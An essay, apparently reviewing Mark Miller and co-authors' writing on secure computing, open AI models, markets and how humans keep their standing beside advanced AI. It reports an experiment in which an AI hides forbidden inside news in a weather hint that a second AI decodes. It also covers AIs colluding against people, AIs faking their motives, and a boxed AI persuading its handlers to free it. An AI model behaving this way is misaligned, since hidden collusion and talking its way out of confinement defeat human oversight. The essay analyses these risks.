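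In *It's Time for Secure OS* (2025), Gernot Heiser reports that sending a message from one program to another and back takes 986 processor cycles on the seL4 kernel, of which the hardware alone needs 790. Google's Zircon kernel takes 8,157. Heiser is one of seL4's developers, so he has an interest in the comparison, but it suggests that speed isn't the main obstacle to adoption. The larger obstacle is the trillions of dollars' worth of software already built on insecure systems.

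A secure base also doesn't protect the programs that run on it. In 2016 hackers exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund built as a smart contract, and took $60 million. Ethereum, the underlying blockchain, had worked as designed. Its users then changed the software to undo the theft, which Peterson and colleagues call "a terrible precedent" because the system was supposed to be impossible to override.

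### Software flaws and codebreaking

In 2017 the three authors expected attackers to build software that could find new flaws by itself, and wrote that existing systems were "not going to survive" it. They thought this would probably happen before human-level AI arrived. Miller explains in *Computational Markets & Agoric Systems* that the damage has been limited so far because attacks take human effort, and that AI is changing this.

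Companies have had little reason to prepare. Peterson and colleagues compare a small software project to someone fleeing a bear, who only has to outrun the other people. Attackers go after bigger targets first, and by the time a project is big enough to attract them, it can afford to manage the damage without fixing the cause. Automated attacks would end the protection of being small, because software can search small targets as well as large ones.

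The forecast was right that AI would learn to find flaws, but defenders can use the same tools. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes on his blog, in *Entries Tagged "computer security"*, that AI is getting better at both finding and patching flaws. A lot then depends on whether repairs reach users before attacks do. The proposed remedy of replacing the foundations still looks sensible, but without it there may be a long and expensive race between attackers and defenders rather than a sudden collapse.

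Miller said in 2024 that defenders in cryptography have an exponential advantage that "may as well be absolute." A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. An attacker who tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and each extra bit would double the time.

That calculation assumes that the attacker has to guess. A mathematical shortcut could make guessing unnecessary, and for most widely used ciphers, nobody has proved that none exists. People trust these ciphers because decades of attempts to break them, mostly by humans, have failed. Without a proof, a more intelligent attacker might still succeed.

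That makes "absolute" too strong a word. An AI that found a shortcut for breaking a widely used cipher could also threaten smart contracts and blockchains, which rely on cryptography throughout.

### Open models and unreleased ones

Miller doubts that secrecy can work for long. He argued at Vision Weekend that if someone needs only problem-solving ability to come up with a dangerous idea, an open AI model can supply that ability without the big laboratories' filters. In his view, any lasting solution has to cope with dangerous ideas becoming public. He wants people to build more open models and spread them widely, as the "cypherpunks" did with encryption in the 1990s. This small group of programmers gave encryption to so many people that the US government had to accept it.

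Encryption mostly helps defenders, though, while an AI model can help either side. If open models spread before secure software does, attackers benefit first. Miller says that attackers have the advantage against today's software, and that the balance is harder to predict in the physical world. His case for open models is therefore much stronger in a world that has already adopted his defenses than it is today.

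Open models could also stop one developer from pulling far ahead. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can take all the copies back, so its abilities stay widely available. But a company can keep its strongest model private, and open models limit its lead only if they stay close to that model. Outsiders can't measure that gap by comparing public models.

In 2017 Peterson and colleagues cited OpenAI as an ally because its founders planned to distribute AI widely as a safety strategy. Sam Altman, a co-founder, thought a future in which many AIs restrain a few bad actors was more likely than "a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else." Two companies with similar models can check each other to some extent, so they are not a singleton, but they are far from a world of small players.

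### AIs that cooperate with one another

Many small AIs could still act together against everybody else. If ten AIs each held a tenth of the world's resources, each would be a small player, but six acting together would outweigh the rest. Miller and his co-authors concede that AIs may collude, and describe an experiment by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. The researchers gave an AI investment adviser bad inside news about Microsoft and told it that it could talk about the weather but not reveal the news. When asked about Microsoft, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. A human reader would have missed the hint, but a second AI decoded it and used it in its investment advice.

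AIs might also be better than people at making binding promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. The Foresight Institute chapter cites work by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that programs able to read each other's code could cooperate here, because each could prove what the other would do. People can't show each other their source code, and the chapter warns that AIs could "out-cooperate" them in this way.

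Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once. The programmer George Hotz disagrees in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot 2023). He thinks AIs will remain "inscrutable weight matrices," huge tables of numbers with no readable program to prove things about. This describes current AIs well, and if it stays true, AIs would find it harder to conspire. But two copies of the same model might predict each other's choices without proof.

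Miller and his co-authors hope that people will use the abilities that let AIs make reliable contracts. For example, Alice and Bob could each have an agent whose code the other can check, and Alice's agent would hand over her work only when Bob's arrives. But these abilities also let AIs make reliable contracts with one another against people. Different kinds of AI watching one another might expose some plots, though Miller and his co-authors offer no general solution and write that society may have to "grow into" one.

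### The active shield

Secure software can't stop a homemade biological virus or a swarm of armed drones. In the Foresight Institute's *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, Miller and his co-authors worry that such weapons will become cheap enough for a few people to kill almost everyone. They reject world government as a solution because the worst people would compete to capture it. They instead propose Drexler's idea of an "active shield."

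Sensors would watch for dangerous activity almost everywhere and encrypt what they recorded. They would reveal information only when it met conditions that everyone had agreed on beforehand, as a sniffer dog reacts to explosives without exposing the rest of a bag. Machines would then stop the threat by force. Many parties would run parts of the shield and watch each other, and if one part went rogue, the rest would combine against it.

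The 2017 paper describes the finished system as "an effective monopoly of force." Miller and his co-authors admit to a "great fear" that it would itself be a permanent military takeover. Unlike a singleton, it would have no single owner, but someone who objected to its rules would have nowhere to go. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as aggression and which technologies are too dangerous to allow. People disagree deeply about these questions too, although they are narrower than the question of what everyone should want.

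The watchers would also have trouble checking one another. If one part of the shield attacked somebody, the others could see it, but they might never notice it leaking private information. Building the shield could provoke the first strike it is meant to prevent, since whoever had it ready first could use it to take over. The authors have "no simple answer" to this. They also accept that the United States and China would have to give up a lot of military power, and that either country could build a shield without the safeguards just as easily as one with them. The NSA once faced a similar choice with ThinThread, a prototype that kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. It cancelled ThinThread in favor of a program without those protections.

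## Whether civilization would still serve humans whom AIs outdo

Peterson and colleagues claim that civilization serves human interests only if people have something to offer in exchange, either skill or capital. Capital includes physical things and legal rights such as company shares. Many people have no capital and live off their skills. The three authors expect those skills to have "little or no economic value" once advanced AI is widely used.

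The condition matters because civilization's tropism depends on people being able to refuse a deal, so that anyone who needs their help has to make a better offer. For example, a worker can get a raise by threatening to leave. If nobody needs the worker, the threat has no effect, even though every deal is still voluntary.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

*Gaming the Future* is more hopeful about work. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann accept that AIs may eventually outcompete people at everything, but reply that an AI could still gain by specializing and trading with people. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose an AI with a robot body and a human, Alice, can each write reports or do repairs.

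| | Reports per hour | Repairs per hour | Reports given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but Alice and the AI both gain if she does a repair in exchange for five reports. Alice gets five reports for an hour in which she could have written only one. The AI writes five reports in exchange for a repair that would have taken it as long as writing ten.

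This works because the AI's time is scarce, so an hour of repairs means an hour without reports. But owners can copy software. Suppose anyone can rent another AI and robot for $1 an hour. They do ten repairs an hour, at ten cents each, so nobody will pay Alice more than ten cents for the one repair she does in that time. Reports now cost a cent each, so she can buy ten with her hourly wage, which is the best rate the AI could have offered in the first example without losing by the trade. Alice gets the whole benefit of trading but earns only 80 cents in an eight-hour day, which isn't enough to live on if her food and rent cost $10 a day.

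Cheap AI would bring many prices down, so $10 may be too high. But growing food and housing people take land and energy, which the owners of AIs would also want. A shortage of chips or energy would help Alice by making AIs more expensive to rent, but a shortage of energy would also raise her bills.

The 2017 paper's abstract predicts that humans "will have little comparative advantage." Alice technically still has one at ten cents an hour, but it earns her very little. The book's claim that trade would continue is therefore consistent with the paper's claim that people couldn't live on what they earned from it.

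The book's last chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, comes close to accepting this. It quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence because populations can grow faster than income. Even if income doubled only once a century, after a million years it would have doubled 10,000 times and grown by a factor of about 10^3000, while our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms.

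Miller and his co-authors answer that subsistence need not mean suffering. They argue that future work will be mental, and that miserable minds have no obvious advantage over happy ones at such work. They also expect large "pockets" where people choose to grow slowly and keep a surplus. But an AI subsists on electricity and hardware, while a person needs food, a home and a long childhood. A wage that keeps an AI running could be far too low to keep a human alive, so people could stay in one of those pockets only if they owned something.

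### Inheritance Day

Peterson and colleagues expect extraordinarily fast growth once the economy no longer needs human skill, so owning capital could pay very well. They cite Hanson's description of an economy that doubles in weeks. If savings doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. The difficulty is getting capital to people who have none. Taking it from its present owners would provoke resistance, so Peterson and colleagues look to resources that nobody owns yet, nearly all of which are in space.

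They adopt a proposal from Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. On "Inheritance Day," every person alive would receive an equal share of the universe's unclaimed resources, to keep or sell. Hal Finney (2001) reproduces Drexler's reasons in a mailing-list post, *Re: Land rights*. If people could keep whatever they reached first, someone might release self-copying machines to claim everything. If people kept redividing space equally, the groups with the most children would take a growing share until everybody was poor. With a single grant, parents would have to provide for their children out of their own shares.

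Drexler proposed April 12, 2011 for the grant, but the date passed without one. It was the fiftieth anniversary of Yuri Gagarin's flight and the thirtieth of the first space shuttle's, and he thought people would agree more easily on a date that stood out. If someone found a way to multiply human reproduction tenfold before then, the date would move back to the previous April 12. Notes from a Foresight Institute discussion of property in space include a similar concern about any such dividend, that people might have children or migrate to collect more unless the headcount were instantaneous.

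According to a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase, if ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, trade will put resources to efficient use no matter who owns them first. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the first owners end up comfortable, even though it seems to favor giving people their whole share at once. Someone who sold a whole share cheaply would have nothing left to live on, and few people have experience managing capital, let alone asteroids. Peterson and colleagues would therefore release a little immediately and hold most of it in trust, as wealthy parents do for underage children. They cite the precedent of Poland, where 27 million people received a stake in former state enterprises through competing investment funds.

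They admit that nobody knows how to define an equal share. Two people can divide a cake by letting one cut and the other choose. In 2016 Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie published a method that works for any number of people, but it may need far too many steps to be practical for billions of people.

Finney objected that ownership would be hard to enforce from Earth. A homesteader is there to deal with intruders, while an owner on Earth may not even notice them. He imagined settlers turning asteroids into fortresses and making the deeds back home "so much worthless paper." Drexler's plan assumed that his active shields would protect owners, so it would work only if people had already settled who controls the shields. The law would also need to change, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space.

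The grant might also pay out too late. Fast growth makes capital valuable, but it makes distant payments almost worthless today. If money doubles every month, a dollar due next month is worth 50 cents now, and a claim that pays a billion billion dollars in five years would sell for about 87 cents. Such growth couldn't last long, and asteroids could pay sooner than stars, but even light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. People would probably need a basic income in the early years. Peterson and colleagues treat that as a separate policy, funded from wealth that people already own, which governments could combine with the grant.

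The later book gives the idea much less weight. The last chapter of the 2022 edition includes "a property rights regime" among its proposals, but the revision Duettmann posted in 2024 omits it from the matching passage. Neither version of the chapter mentions Inheritance Day. The revised AI chapter relies instead on trade and on people strengthening their own position with AI, biotechnology and neurotechnology. This leaves a gap, because the 2017 paper relied on capital to support people who could no longer earn enough by working.

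### Would AIs respect human property?

Miller and his co-authors want future minds to be better off keeping the rules than trying to overthrow them. Whether they are depends partly on how much humans own. If AIs held 99 percent of all resources and humans held 1 percent, seizing the human share would make the AIs about 1 percent richer, which is hardly worth a dangerous fight. If humans held 90 percent, seizing it could multiply the AIs' wealth by ten. Inheritance Day is closer to the second case, because it gives every unclaimed resource to people.

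A claim to a much smaller share of the universe might be safer and still give humans plenty. Peterson and colleagues quote Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. He calculated that a single galaxy out of 100 billion would provide 50 star systems for every person alive.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, which Peter Salib co-wrote, proposes letting AIs own property and make contracts so that they would have something to lose in a conflict with humans. An AI that owns things has a reason to want property to be secure, but it might want that security only for AIs. European colonists enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived on it. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a response to the book, calls it "very optimistic" about AIs being cooperative.

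### Orangutans and ants

A reader of the 2024 edition compared humanity's prospects to those of orangutans. The reader wrote that voluntary dealings have been great for humans but not for orangutans, which don't participate well in society. Orangutans are good at things humans aren't, but this hasn't given them a place in the economy. Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Borneo had lost more than 100,000 orangutans in 16 years through hunting and deforestation. The reader expected AIs to push humans aside in a similar way without breaking any rules.

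The reader also doubted that people could keep up by merging with AIs, since the world's best chess player isn't a human-AI team. Such teams beat computers for a while in the 2000s, but the computers kept improving.

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes a similar comparison. Grace thinks humans don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate, rather than because ants have nothing to offer. Ants could clean places that people can't reach, for instance, if someone could explain the job and agree on a payment with them. AIs and humans can already talk to each other, so they could make deals that people and ants can't.

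That is a good reason to expect some trade, but the ants' wages might still be very low. Orangutans' main problem is that they live on land people want for other purposes and have no title to it, not that they lack customers.

Miller and his co-authors blame cruelty to animals on the lack of voluntary arrangements between species. They say humans have a chance to set boundaries before stronger minds arrive. That does distinguish humans from orangutans, which had no say in Borneo's land laws. But laws help only as long as someone is willing to enforce them, and people may lose much of their influence over whether that happens.

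### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe how people could lose that influence without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a ruler has to worry that troops will refuse to fire on a crowd. If AIs did these jobs and AI companies paid most of the taxes, neglecting citizens would harm the government much less.

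No one would have to plan this. A company that insisted on human managers might lose business to one that didn't, and a state might fear falling behind its rivals. Companies that no longer needed workers could also use their wealth to influence laws in ways that made it even easier to do without people.

This also suggests a different explanation for the improvement that Miller credits to inventions that divide power. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Varieties of Doom* argues that humanism spread because ordinary people became valuable to economies and armies in a new way, and that automation is reversing this. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war that needed millions of them as soldiers and factory workers. If people's usefulness was the main cause, separation of powers and individual rights may not survive once people are no longer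 useful.

Pensioners are evidence for Miller's side. Most of them no longer work, yet their pensions make up a large share of public spending in many countries. They vote, and younger people expect to grow old too. So people can keep a claim on society after it stops needing their labor. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom are their children, and no country has tried supporting nearly everyone this way.

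AI could also give citizens new influence. If everyone had an AI that reliably worked for them, it could read every proposed law and warn them about the ones that would weaken their position. People might then notice that they were losing influence early enough to vote against it. The AIs would have to serve their owners faithfully even when the owners couldn't check their work, which would require solving much of the alignment problem.

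### When people agree to bad deals

The reader who raised the orangutan problem pointed out that humans make systematic mistakes, so even people with plenty to trade might agree to trades with a superintelligent AI that leave them worse off. Reliably detecting which trades are good for people would require solving key parts of the alignment problem, which Miller hoped to avoid by relying on consent.

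The book's definition of Pareto-preferred changes doesn't rule out such a trade, since someone who falls for a clever sales pitch does prefer the deal, at least when signing. A definition based on whether people end up better off would exclude the deal, but someone would then have to decide what "better off" means.

In the Foresight Institute's AI chapter, the three authors recognize part of the danger. People can fake their motives only to a limited extent because their emotions show, and much of civilization's stability depends on this limit. AIs may have no such limit, which the authors call "frightening."

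In 2017 Peterson and colleagues were less worried about persuasion. Bostrom had warned that a superintelligence confined to a text interface might talk its handlers into releasing it. They couldn't rule this out, but they found that degree of gullibility implausible and suggested experiments. In a study published in 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4, an AI model from 2023. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters 64 percent of the time when it had basic personal information about its opponent. Changing someone's view in a short debate is much easier than getting them to give up something valuable, but GPT-4 is also far weaker than the AIs Bostrom had in mind.

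The law can protect people without a complete theory of what is best for them, because its rules can cover how a seller gets someone to agree. It punishes fraud, and in the European Union people usually have 14 days to cancel an online purchase. These rules work less well against a persuader that never lies but picks the true facts most likely to mislead a particular person.

The book treats 18 as a crude but useful age limit for consent, and says that people will have to negotiate such limits because philosophy can't supply them. Compared with a superintelligence, every human might count as a child. Peterson and colleagues make that comparison when they propose to hold most of each person's inheritance in trust. They don't think consent alone would protect people, so the trust would block trades that the owners wanted to make. It would also need trustees whom the owners could rely on, and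 by then those trustees might be AIs.

### The Norm Hardy Prize

Miller gave a partial answer at Vision Weekend in 2024, when he described "an alignment problem in the small." In the Foresight Institute recording, he said that engineers know how to build secure systems but don't yet know how to make sure users understand what they are authorizing. The institute's Norm Hardy Prize supports work on this problem. It is named for the late computer scientist known for describing how an attacker can trick a program into misusing powers it legitimately holds.

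People can be tricked in much the same way. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The cryptography worked as designed, but the thieves had tampered with the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers. The staff saw what looked like a routine transaction and signed one that gave the thieves control of the funds.

A better interface could have shown them. It could also help someone who asks an AI agent to book a trip and doesn't realize they have also given it access to their savings. But suppose Alice is selling her claim to an asteroid. The interface can show her the price, the buyer and that she can't undo the sale. If an AI has spent months persuading her that she will never need the asteroid, she may understand every term and sell it anyway.
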